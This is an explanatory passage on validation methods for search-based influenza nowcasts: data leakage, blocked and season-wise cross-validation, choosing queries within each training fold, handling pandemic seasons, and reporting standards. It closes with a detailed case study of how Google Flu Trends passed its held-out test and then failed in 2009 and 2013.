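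Weather data show how much this can matter. *RainCheck* (2026) describes models that predict the next day's rain at weather stations in Bangladesh. With a random split, the training data include about 80% of the other stations' records for the day being predicted. A model that used only the station and the date had an AUC of 0.889 with this split, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the test data came from later years than the training data, no model scored above 0.879, even with the previous week's rainfall as an input. Someone who saw only the random-split results would conclude that the station and date predict rain better than recent weather does.

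One solution is to hold out the same period everywhere. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) compares random splits with leaving out a whole state and with leaving out the entire study region for a particular date. For flu, the equivalent of leaving out a date is to hold out the same weeks in all ten regions.

No way of dividing Bodnar and Salathé's 34 weeks could make up for having only one season, because the training and test data would still have come from the same epidemic, the same news events and much the same Twitter users. Their data can show that a test is too easy, but not how any of the models would have done in 2012–13. Scores from different kinds of split also aren't comparable. As Bodnar and Salathé point out, a model with a higher score on held-out weeks may be no better than one with a lower score on held-out regions.

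### The case for holding out blocks

Instead of scattered weeks, a modeller can hold out a long run of consecutive weeks, so that most held-out weeks have no close neighbours in the training data. Statisticians call this blocking. Much of the evidence for it comes from ecology, where nearby places resemble each other, as neighbouring weeks do.

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, tested how well different ways of splitting data estimate a model's true error. They simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four environmental variables. They fitted a model to each landscape and measured its true error by applying it to the other 99. Holding out random cells gave error estimates that were far too low, while holding out blocks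 of neighbouring cells gave estimates much closer to the true error. The blocks had to be a good deal wider than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated.

Random splits can also lead a modeller to choose the wrong model. In another of their simulations, the task was to choose between eight models of increasing complexity, using data from 50 related species. Random cross-validation and ordinary leave-one-out selected the right model in at most 18% of runs, and usually selected one that was too complex. The best method, which modelled the relationships between species directly, selected the right one in 60%, and blocked cross-validation also did well.

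According to Roberts and colleagues, a random split may give a fair estimate of a model's error if the model will only be used within the same period and places as its training data. For flu, this would apply if CDC had lost a few weeks of an old season and wanted to fill them in. But a nowcast has to work in a period that the training data don't cover, and they say blocking is necessary for this.

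Blocking can also make a test too hard. If a modeller holds out the only severe winter on record, the model has to estimate ILI levels higher than any in its training data. Roberts and colleagues warn that this can overstate the error for ordinary conditions, and recommend keeping blocks no larger than necessary. This objection is weaker for flu than for many other uses, because a nowcast may have to handle a winter worse than any on record.

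A modeller might try to save data by dropping only a few weeks on either side of each held-out week. In the simulated landscapes, a similar buffer worked well once it was as wide as the range over which errors were correlated. But when Roberts and colleagues modelled where Douglas-fir trees grow in western North America, accuracy kept falling as the buffer widened well beyond 220 km, where the correlation in the model's errors had practically disappeared. They think the model had overfitted the geography, which hid some of the correlation. A gap of a few weeks could be too short for a flu model for the same reason.

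### When ordinary k-fold is valid

There is a respectable argument for random hold-out. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that ordinary k-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated. An autoregressive model predicts a series from its own past values, for instance this week's ILI from that of the previous two weeks. They also report that cross-validation compares well with testing on a later part of the series, and it has the advantage of using all the data.

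Holding out random weeks can work even though neighbouring weeks are similar, because that similarity does no harm if the model has already accounted for it. The test becomes too easy when the part the model can't explain is also similar from one week to the next.

The algebra makes this clearer. Let μ be the expected ILI in a held-out week, ε the noise that is added to it, and m the model's estimate. The official figure is μ + ε, so the squared error is

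(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + 2(μ − m)ε + (μ − m)².

The first term is the same for every model, and the last measures how far the model's estimate is from the expected level. The middle term averages zero if the estimate m is unrelated to the noise ε in the held-out week. But if m tends to be high when ε is high, the middle term is negative on average and the model looks better than it is.

Suppose a model predicts the expected level exactly but adds the average noise of the two neighbouring weeks, as an interpolating model would. If the noise is independent from week to week, the model's average squared error is 1.5 times the variance of the noise, both on held-out weeks and in a new season. If the noise instead has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring weeks and 0.64 between weeks two apart, the average squared error falls to 0.22 times the variance on randomly held-out weeks but rises to 1.82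 times in a new season. The random test then understates the new-season squared error by a factor of about eight.

Uncorrelated errors may not be quite enough, either. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) uses the same decomposition to show that a bias generally remains for autoregressive models. If the modeller holds out week 6, its ILI is still an input for predicting week 7, so the noise in week 6 still affects the model's coefficients. This doesn't happen with the last week of the series, because no later week uses it as an input. The bias disappears as the series gets longer, and Lusompa doesn't calculate how large it is in practice, so this is a smaller worry than correlated errors.

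### Whether nowcasts meet the condition

Nowcasts that rely only on searches or posts aren't autoregressive, so the result of Bergmeir and colleagues doesn't directly apply to them. Doll, Liesch and colleagues (2026), in *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction*, predicted groundwater levels from weather data alone, which is similar to estimating ILI from searches alone. They argue that such models are less restricted in how they can be validated, because the values being predicted never appear among the inputs. Keeping those values out of the inputs removes the leak that Lusompa describes, as long as official flu figures don't prompt people to search, but it doesn't address correlated errors.

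A nowcast's errors can be expected to correlate from week to week. If a news story makes healthy people search for flu, it will probably do so for several weeks, and the estimates will be too high throughout. The best direct evidence comes from *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), which examined the first 30 weeks or so after Google updated the system in autumn 2013. The errors were significantly autocorrelated nationally and in nine of the ten regions.

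Last month's errors help predict this month's only if the errors are correlated. Lazer and colleagues found that they probably did help with Google's estimates. Those estimates had an average error of 0.211 percentage points, and a model that combined them with past CDC figures, the time of year and Google's recent errors reduced this to 0.085. The national improvement wasn't statistically significant with so few weeks, but the improvement across the regions was.

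This is only one system, and a nowcast that also uses recent ILI figures may have less correlated errors. A modeller can check this with the software that Caceres and Hyndman wrote for k-fold testing of autoregressive models, which runs a Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation in the model's errors on the held-out data. If the test finds any, they advise against using the cross-validation result, because it may be too optimistic.

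Even if a fitted model's errors show no autocorrelation, random folds may not be safe for a nowcast with hundreds of inputs. Roberts and colleagues explain that a model can use irrelevant inputs to absorb the autocorrelation, so they recommend holding out blocks regardless.

A modeller who rejects random weeks need not test only on the end of the record. Doll and colleagues compared three ways of estimating a model's error, using weekly data from 100 wells in the German state of Brandenburg. Blocked cross-validation gave the most representative estimates, and holding out a single recent period gave the most uncertain ones, since that period might be unusual. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, which covers 174 real series, also favours blocked cross-validation when a series is stationary. For series whose behaviour changes over time, the most accurate method was to test on several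 periods, training only on earlier data each time. This last result is probably more relevant to a flu nowcast, because people's search habits change over the years.

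## How to hold out whole seasons

A modeller who tests a nowcast on a held-out season can train it on all the other seasons, only the earlier ones, or only the most recent few. The choice matters because search habits change over the years. A model trained on seasons both before and after the test season has an advantage it won't have in real use.

### Three ways to choose the training seasons

Leave-one-season-out testing is cross-validation with whole seasons as the folds. For each season, the modeller trains a model on all the others and tests it on that season.

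With a growing window, the modeller trains only on past seasons. They train on season 1 and test on season 2, then train on seasons 1 and 2 and test on season 3, and so on. With a sliding window, they also train only on past seasons, but use a fixed number of the most recent ones, such as the last three.

Here is an invented example in which people search about flu a little more every year. In the week when ILI reaches 4%, there are 20 flu searches per 100,000 in the first winter, 22 in the second, and so on up to 30 in the sixth. A simple model assumes that ILI is proportional to searches:

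estimated ILI% = 4 × (this season's searches) / (average searches in the training seasons).

The correct answer in every row is 4.0%.

| Season tested | Searches per 100,000 | Leave one season out | Growing window | Last three seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.1 | – | – |
| 2 | 22 | 3.4 | 4.4 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 3.8 | 4.6 | – |
| 4 | 26 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 28 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 30 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

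The leave-one-season-out estimates are too low in the early seasons and too high in the later ones, so their average error is almost zero. A modeller who saw only that column would conclude that the model isn't biased. The growing window shows that the model would have overestimated flu every year, by more each time. In season 7, with 32 searches, a model trained on all six earlier seasons would give 5.1%, and one trained on the last three would give 4.6%.

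### What each design is good for

Leave-one-season-out testing is best for comparing methods when there are few seasons. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, used it for flu forecasts they had developed for CDC's annual forecasting contest. They consider real-time forecasts a cleaner test, but new data arrive only once a week and a method's accuracy can vary a lot from one season to the next. Leaving out one season at a time gave them six test seasons, from 2010–11 to 2015–16. For each, they trained on the other seasons "as if they were past seasons".

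Modellers use the same design for other diseases. *A Data-Parsimonious Model for Long-Term Risk Assessments of West Nile Virus Spillover* (2025) left out each year from 2006 to 2024 in turn, and its model had lower error than a simple baseline in every one.

Comparisons of this kind are fairly safe because every method trains on the same later seasons, though a flexible method may gain more from those seasons than a simple one. The error is not a good estimate of next winter's error, because next winter there will be no later seasons to train on.

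*Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) trained its networks on every season except the test one to compare them with Dante, an earlier flu forecasting model that had been trained that way. It describes training on later data as inappropriate, and also reports results for networks trained only on data up to the August before each test season.

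A growing window is better for testing how a nowcast would have performed if it had been running all along. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) give a good example in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. They had weekly US searches and CDC figures from 2004 to 2013, and tested five seasons, from 2008–09 to 2012–13. For each test season, they trained on everything from January 2004 to the end of the season before. They kept only queries whose correlation with ILI was at least 0.5 in the training data. This also removed negatively correlated queries, such as searches for snake bite treatment, which probably only indicate that it isn't winter.

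Lampos and colleagues took similar care with a second model, which combined the search-based estimates with recent CDC figures. This model has to learn how much weight to give the search-based estimates, and it would give them too much if it were trained on estimates for weeks that the search model had already been fitted to. They therefore trained it only on estimates for held-out seasons. The first of these was 2008–09, so the first season they could test the combined model on was 2009–10. To make a fair comparison with Google Flu Trends, they also rebuilt its method on the same data and tested it in the same way. Their best search-only model had about half the error of the rebuilt version.

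Training only on the past doesn't remove every leak. A modeller may make some choices once, for all the test seasons, after seeing the whole record. For example, Lampos and colleagues sorted queries into 10 clusters in every test of one model, and they report trying other numbers. If the test results influence a choice like this, the measured error will be slightly too low. Another leak comes from using official figures that CDC revised after the date of the estimate.

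A growing window also gives the early tests less training data than the later ones. If a model improves over the years, this could be because it has more data or because the later winters were easier to predict.

Some modellers also retrain during the test season. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024) started with five seasons (156 weeks) of US data, then refitted its models every week from autumn 2015 to April 2019, adding the test season's figures up to that date. This is closer to how a real system would work, and each week's data is still unseen when the model predicts it. But the result is for a model that is refitted through the winter, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the result for a model fixed in the autumn.

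A sliding window is useful if old data may do more harm than good. In the example above, it helped because search habits changed steadily. If habits had stayed the same and the data had just been noisy, the longer record would have been better. Lampos and colleagues left the best length as an open question. A modeller can try several lengths but has to choose between them using earlier seasons, because choosing the length that does best on the test seasons is another leak.

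All three designs benefit from the summer gap. In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a flu forecasting system whose machine-learning components they didn't train on the off-season, about 21 weeks from May to the end of September. They point out that this naturally leaves a gap between training and test data, which economic forecasters often have to create deliberately. The last training week is then months away from the first test week, so the model can't do well just by filling in between neighbouring weeks.

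### Choosing queries again for every test

Modellers who screen queries using all the seasons have no independent test data left, even if they then leave some seasons out of the fitting. Cancer researchers made the same mistake when selecting genes, and Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed how large the resulting bias can be.

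They used 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 normal, with activity levels for 2,000 genes in each. They shuffled the labels at random, so the genes contained no information about which samples were labelled tumours, and did this 20 times. When they chose genes using all 62 samples and cross-validated afterwards, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they chose the genes again inside each training set, the error was 40% to 45%, which is about what guessing would give.

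The mistake also matters when the inputs do contain information. With the real labels and another method of choosing genes, the lowest uncorrected error was 6.5%, from a rule that used three genes. The corrected estimates were about 15%.

For each test season, the modeller of a flu nowcast should go back to the full list of candidate queries, calculate their correlations with ILI in the training seasons only, and use those correlations to choose queries. The chosen list will differ each time. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that gene lists chosen in this way may have only a few genes in common. This isn't an error, because the test measures the whole procedure for building a model, not one particular list. To build the model for real use, the modeller runs the same procedure once more on all the seasons.

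The same rule applies to scaling. *Learning from pandemics* trained its seasonal flu models on three seasons and tested them on a fourth, but first rescaled the cases and searches in each season to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ILI in three successive months is 1%, 2% and 3% in a mild winter and 2%, 4% and 6% in a severe one, both become −1, 0 and 1 after rescaling. The test can therefore show whether searches follow the shape of the epidemic, but not whether the model can tell a mild winter from a severe one. In real use, nobody can calculate a winter's mean until the winter is over. The paper also set the start and end of each season by eye, which also requires the whole curve.

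Huang (2024), in *Optimizing Validation Methods for Influenza-Like Illness Rate Prediction Models Using Web Queries*, avoids this by scaling each query with its lowest and highest values in the training data:

scaled value = (searches − training minimum) / (training maximum − training minimum).

Search volume scaled by the minimum and maximum of the training seasons always falls between 0 and 1 in the training data. In a test season it can reach 1.3, for instance, if people search more than in any training season, and the model needs to receive that value unchanged.

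Smoothing is safe if it uses only past values. Huang averages each day's searches with those of the previous 13 days, giving about 31% of the weight to the current day. An average centred on the current day would include searches from days that haven't happened yet.

Pretrained models also need to be checked for leakage from their pretraining data. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) calls for leakage-free handling of both the pretraining data and the flu data. Its own pretraining data include weekly COVID-19 deaths in US regions from March 2020 to early 2025. A model pretrained on those deaths and tested on the 2023–24 flu season would already have been trained on figures from the same winter, even though those figures were not for flu.

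### An example with six seasons

The different designs can be combined. Suppose a modeller has six seasons of data and 1,000 candidate queries, and wants to know whether to keep the best 20, 100 or 500. They could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the three versions on seasons 1 to 4 by leaving out one season at a time. Each time, choose the queries and calculate the scaling from the other three seasons.
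2. Rebuild the best version on all of seasons 1 to 4 and check it on season 5.
3. Fix any problems, then write down the complete procedure.
4. Rebuild the model on seasons 1 to 5 by that procedure, and open season 6 once.

Here are some invented results for the first step, as average errors in percentage points of ILI.

| Season left out | 20 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
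| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The modeller picks 100 queries. The error on season 5 is 0.9, because a news story in January doubled searches for a few of them. The modeller limits how much any one query can contribute, and the error on season 5 falls to 0.6. The fix is sensible, but season 5 has now influenced the model, so it has become validation data, and 0.6 is probably too low an estimate of the error on an unseen season.

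The modeller then rebuilds the model on seasons 1 to 5 and tests it on season 6. The error is 0.7, which is the figure to report. If the modeller now tries 200 queries and the error on season 6 falls to 0.5, the new version may be better, but they can't report 0.5 as a test result because season 6 has become validation data. Testing the new version requires a season 7.

The modeller could hold out two seasons instead of one, in case season 6 was unusual. That would leave less data for building the model, and even two seasons would provide only limited evidence of the model's accuracy.

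### Which weeks to use for tuning

In this example, the modeller tuned the model on whole seasons. Many researchers instead tune on the last part of the training data, which can be a strange choice for flu. If the training data end on 31 August, the last 180 days start in early March, so the modeller chooses settings for a winter nowcast mostly by how well they work in spring and summer.

Huang compared six choices of tuning period for a neural network that estimated ILI in England from Google searches. The first was the last 180 days of the training data. Each of the others combined three 60-day periods, one from each of the last three training seasons, around the start, peak or end of the epidemic. Huang trained every version with ten different random starting points and tested it on three seasons. The table gives the average error in ILI consultations per 100,000 people.

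| Tuning period | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 2.20 | 3.64 | 3.37 | 3.07 |
| Last 180 days | 1.67 | 2.86 | 2.70 | 2.41 |
| Three starts | 1.48 | 3.18 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Three peaks | 1.57 | 3.46 | 2.25 | 2.43 |
| Three ends | 1.76 | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.61 |
| Start, then peak, then end | 1.93 | 3.37 | 2.30 | 2.53 |
| End, then peak, then start | 1.74 | 3.02 | 1.88 | 2.22 |

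(The averages here come from the seasonal figures, and two of them differ from Huang's own.)

For nowcasts, any tuning was better than none. The best average, 2.22, is 28% below the error with default settings. Which period to use is much less clear, since a different one worked best in each season. The last two rows both use one start, one peak and one end, and differ only in which season each came from. Their averages are 2.53 and 2.22, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the three seasons.

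Huang's significance tests also compare the ten random starting points within a season. They can show that a difference is larger than the chance variation from starting points, but not that it would recur in another winter. Picking the best of six tuning periods by their test results makes the three test seasons validation data for that choice.

Tuning didn't always improve forecasts. For predictions 14 days ahead in 2017–18, which had a much higher peak than the other two seasons, the default settings beat the settings tuned on each of the six periods. A year later, the default settings did far worse than all six tuned settings.

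Tuning on whole seasons seems a reasonable default, because it includes the start, peak and end of each epidemic, and the modeller doesn't have to choose between them. There isn't a strong case here for tuning on any particular set of weeks.

### What to do with pandemic years

During a pandemic, both disease patterns and people's searches can differ greatly from normal. Modellers can leave pandemic years out, train on them or test on them, and each choice gives a different kind of result.

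Modellers often leave out unusual seasons. Brooks and colleagues removed 2009–10, the season of the swine flu pandemic, from their training data. Ray and colleagues removed 2008–09 and 2009–10, as well as 2020–21 and 2021–22, when there was very little flu. This is reasonable for estimating accuracy in an ordinary winter, but the modeller should then say that the result applies only to such winters.

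Dropping unusual seasons can also leave very little data. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) describe this problem in Delphi's forecasts of hospital admissions. The admissions records began in 2020. After they dropped the first two seasons because of COVID-19, they effectively had two left to train on. The next season, 2024–25, was the worst in 15 years and very different from both. Ordinary flu seasons vary a lot too, and a modeller who removes every unusual year will underestimate that variation.

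Ray and colleagues had even less data, because the same hospital records contained only one typical flu season before 2023–24. They added two other measures of flu with longer histories instead of putting the pandemic seasons back.

Training on a pandemic can help separate queries that follow flu from those that only follow the calendar. If an outbreak peaks in the autumn, only the queries that follow illness will peak with it. *Learning from pandemics* argues for choosing search terms this way and then using them in ordinary seasons. The risk is choosing queries that are specific to the pandemic. When Huang ranked queries by their correlation with ILI over all the training data from 2008 onwards, five of the top 50 contained "swine flu". None did when the ranking used only the most recent five years, so Huang used that shorter period to choose queries.

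Testing on a pandemic shows whether a nowcast would work in an emergency, when people may need it most. Lampos and colleagues held out 2009–10 as a test season and trained their two new search-only models on data from before the pandemic, so the test fairly represented what would have happened. Both models failed to capture the height of the peak. For later test seasons, the training data included 2009–10.

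A poor result in a pandemic year can also mean that what the official measure counts has changed. In early 2020, for example, ILI began to include people with COVID-19. *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (2020) found that established flu forecasting methods couldn't adapt to the resulting rise, and added COVID-19 data to its own model. A model that missed this rise failed to predict its target, ILI, even if it was right about flu.

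Modellers should usually report scores for ordinary and pandemic seasons separately, since a single average would hide the difference. They should also decide how to treat unusual seasons before seeing any scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a season unusual because the model did badly in it.

### Standard names and reporting rules

Medical statisticians usually distinguish between internal, temporal and external validation. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as testing a model on the same population it was developed on, for example by cross-validation. Temporal validation uses a later period from the same setting, and external validation uses a different setting, such as another country. In the six-season example, the comparisons within seasons 1 to 4 are internal validation and the test on season 6 is temporal. There is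 no external validation, so the result doesn't show that the nowcast would work elsewhere.

Because "validation data" is ambiguous, Collins and colleagues call the data for the final test "evaluation data".

Althouse and colleagues recommend three stages for nowcasts built on new data streams. Researchers should first develop the model by repeatedly training and testing it on subsets of the data. They should then test it only once, at the end of the study, on data kept entirely out of development. Finally, they should evaluate the model openly on new data as it arrives. Althouse and colleagues call the second stage external validation, although if the held-out data came from a later season in the same country, it would be temporal validation in the sense above.

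Ideally, they add, the developers shouldn't be able to see the final set at all. This is hard to arrange for flu because CDC publishes its figures. A modeller who has promised not to open season 6 may still remember that it peaked late and design the model accordingly. Only a season that hasn't happened yet is certain to be unseen, which is a good reason for the third stage. Another reason is that people's behaviour can change, so a nowcast that passes its tests in one period or place may later stop working.

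Two sets of guidelines cover what researchers should report. TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for models that predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes, but much of it also makes sense for nowcasts. EPIFORGE is specifically for epidemic forecasts, and *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) explains each of its items. Here is how some of them would apply to the six-season example.

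| Item | What the modeller would report |
|---|---|
| Prospective or retrospective (EPIFORGE 4) | Retrospective |
| Selection of inputs (TRIPOD+AI 9a) | The 100 of 1,000 queries that best matched ILI, chosen again in each training set |
| Data processing (EPIFORGE 7) | Scaling from training seasons only, and a limit on each query's contribution, added after season 5 |
| Validation method (EPIFORGE 10) | Three versions compared on seasons 1 to 4, two on season 5 and one on season 6; the modeller could have seen the official figures for season 6 |
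| Comparison model (EPIFORGE 12) | The error on season 6 from repeating the last official figure |
| Differences between training and test data (TRIPOD+AI 16) | Any change in how CDC defined or collected ILI between seasons 1 to 5 and season 6 |

The number of versions at each stage is especially useful to know, since the best of many may owe its score to luck.

Neither checklist specifies how to test a model. Researchers could follow both and still hold out random weeks, but readers would at least be able to tell.

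## Google Flu Trends passed its held-out season and later failed

Google Flu Trends was a public website that estimated the current level of flu from Google searches. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008, expanded it to 29 countries and stopped running it in 2015. Its developers had tested it on 42 weeks of held-out data, and it did extremely well. Within six months of the launch, it missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. In January 2013, a revised version estimated more than twice as much influenza-like illness as the CDC reported.

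### From 50 million queries to 45

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the original model. The team started with weekly US counts of the 50 million most common queries and divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. A query's share of all searches doesn't rise just because more people are using Google.

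The model had a single input:

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + ε

Here, I is the proportion of doctor visits for ILI, Q is the proportion of searches that use one of the chosen queries, α is the coefficient and ε is the error. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Both proportions are small, so if α is 1, doubling Q roughly doubles the estimate of I.

The harder part was choosing the queries:

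1. They tested every query on its own in each of nine US regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. Each region had 128 training weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, all in flu season because CDC gave no regional figures for the rest of the year.
2. For each query and region, they fitted the model to 96 of the weeks and correlated its estimates with CDC's figures for the other 32. They did this four times, holding out different weeks each time.
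3. They averaged each query's 36 correlations, after applying Fisher's transformation, and ranked the queries.
4. They added up the top-ranked queries, tried different numbers of them, and kept the number that best matched held-out weeks, which was 45.
5. They fitted one final model to all 1,152 training points (128 weeks in nine regions), with the same coefficient everywhere.

Ginsberg and colleagues don't state whether the 32 weeks in each held-out group were consecutive. If they were, each group covered about one season. If they were chosen at random, the test used to rank the queries was too easy. Requiring a query to fit all nine regions made chance matches less likely, but not by as much as nine independent tests would, because the regions have similar epidemics.

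All 45 queries had some connection with flu. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to it, including searches about high school basketball, and these 19 made up 56% of that group's search volume. The fit dropped sharply after query 81, "oscar nominations". The developers hadn't removed such queries by hand, and the cut-off at 45 happened to exclude them. But the procedure had still ranked several queries whose volume only follows the calendar among the best 100 out of 50 million.

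### A near-perfect test result

The test data ran from 18 March 2007 to 11 May 2008, about a quarter of the record. The average correlation with CDC's regional figures was 0.97, compared with 0.90 on the training data, and the lowest for any region was 0.92. In a later paper, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues from Google and the CDC say that the held-out correlations were comparable to those in training, which suggested that the model wasn't overfitted.

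Passing the held-out season was reasonable evidence against one kind of overfitting. Queries that had matched the training weeks by chance would mostly have failed on a new season, so the 45 queries evidently had some lasting connection with influenza-like illness (ILI). But because ILI usually rises in winter, the test couldn't show whether the queries tracked illness or only the time of year.

The 42 weeks contained only one complete season, plus about nine weeks from the end of the season before. The complete season was also ordinary, peaking nationally in mid-February, in week 7 of the year. One of the four training seasons had peaked in week 6, and two others had twin peaks, in late December and again in week 7 or 9. A query that became popular every February could therefore have passed.

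The rise in correlation from 0.90 to 0.97 doesn't mean the model had become more accurate. For a high correlation over four seasons, the estimates have to be higher in worse winters. Over a single season, they mainly have to rise and fall at the right times. Correlation also doesn't detect errors of scale, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

Ginsberg and colleagues could see how their approach was doing on the test season while they were still developing the model, because they sent CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions throughout 2007–08. They excluded those weeks from every step of building the final model, and there is no sign that they adjusted it to fit the test season. They also warned that searches by worried healthy people might make the estimates too high in a pandemic, but the model's estimates were too low in the first pandemic after it was built.

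### The failures of 2009 and 2013

A new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread to the United States in spring 2009. Cook and colleagues compared the original model's estimates with CDC's national figures for the first wave, from 29 March to 2 August, and found a correlation of 0.29. In the second wave, from August to December, the correlation was 0.92, but the estimates were far too low. *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model estimated a peak of 4.3%, while CDC's figure was 7.7%.

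The public didn't see most of those autumn estimates, because Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The revised version used about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. Cook and colleagues report that its correlation for the first wave was 0.95. Google had trained the revised model on data up to 13 September, including the whole first wave, so this correlation measures in-sample fit and doesn't show that the repair worked.

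*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) separated the weeks used to fit the model from later weeks. It used R², here the square of the correlation.

| Model | Area | R² in the fitting period | R² afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Original | Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 |
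| Original | New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Revised | United States | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Revised | Mid-Atlantic states | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Revised | New York City | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Five of the six figures fell. The original model's later period even includes the 42 held-out weeks on which it had done so well.

For single epidemics, R² could be high when the estimates were badly wrong. These are Olson and colleagues' national figures:

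| Epidemic | Model | R² | Estimated peak | CDC peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 0.91 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Autumn 2009 | Revised | 0.98 | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 2012–13 | Revised | 0.90 | 10.6% | 6.1% |

The revised model passed a real test in autumn 2009, since most of those weeks came after its training data ended. In 2012–13, its estimates rose and fell roughly in step with CDC's figures, so R² was high, but they implied 2.7 times as much illness above the normal level as CDC's did. Olson and colleagues recommend also checking a model's estimates of when an epidemic starts and peaks, and how large it is in total.

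### Two different answers for spring 2009

Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 for the first wave, equivalent to an R² of 0.08. Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the same model in what they call the early wave. The results differ mainly because the two groups used different weeks.

The two studies covered different weeks, which can affect their results. Olson and colleagues started on 26 April, so their period begins with the peak week (26 April to 2 May) and then follows the decline. Cook and colleagues started four weeks earlier but left out the peak week and the week after it because of the "tremendous media attention" at the time.

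| Week | Official ILI% | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The correlation from week 3 to week 8 is 0.99 because both series fall steadily. It is 0.30 if weeks 1 and 2 are included and weeks 3 and 4 are left out. The estimates are the same in both cases, and they miss the peak by 1.2 points.

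Neither correlation summarizes what happened well. Olson and colleagues found that the original model registered only 3% of the extra illness in CDC's figures that spring. Leaving out the weeks with the most news coverage is also hard to justify when judging a surveillance system, because health officials particularly need estimates then.

### Competing explanations

Many of the original model's queries were about illnesses common every winter. Cook and colleagues sorted them by subject and found that 48% of the search volume was about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, or their symptoms. Another 16% was about related diseases such as strep throat, and only 8% was about symptoms of flu itself. In an ordinary winter, these searches all rise together, but in 2009 people searched for complications much less than expected under the model. A model that used only the query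 "symptoms of flu" kept tracking CDC's figures closely, while models that used "symptoms of bronchitis" or "symptoms of pneumonia" gave estimates much too low.

David Lazer, a political scientist who led two critical analyses of Flu Trends, called it "part flu detector, and part winter detector" in the Live Science article *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. The autumn wave suggests that the flu part was quite large. The original model's estimates got the height of the wave wrong, but they peaked in the same week as CDC's figures, in October, when a model that only followed the calendar would have shown very little.

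The official measure, ILI, may also have shifted. Cook and colleagues suggest that people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would raise ILI without a matching rise in infections or, perhaps, in searches.

The 2012–13 error went in the opposite direction. In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) give Google's explanation. They argue that heavy news coverage of a bad flu season led worried people to search. Google had software to detect and remove sudden spikes in searches, but had built it for bursts lasting three to seven days. In 2012–13, the extra searches continued for much of the season. According to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, Google saw more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before.

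The 2009 revision may have made this problem worse. Queries containing the word "flu" supplied 2% of the search volume in the original model and 38% in the revised one. These queries are more specific to flu than "pneumonia" is, but healthy people are also likely to type them after reading about an outbreak.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. Google's chart of coverage and errors is supposed to start in 2004, but the coverage data seem to begin only in 2010. It therefore leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic, when coverage was probably at least as heavy and the revised model's estimates were fairly good, though largely retrospective. Lazer and colleagues' stronger point is that the errors began too early for news coverage to be the main cause. Flu Trends was above CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September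 2013, which includes the quiet winter of 2011–12.

Lazer and colleagues attribute at least part of the error to changes in Google's search service. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in early 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone who types "flu" and then clicks on a suggested search about treatments makes two flu searches instead of one, without being any more ill. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) presents a successor model and warns that any abrupt change to the search engine would affect that model's accuracy too.

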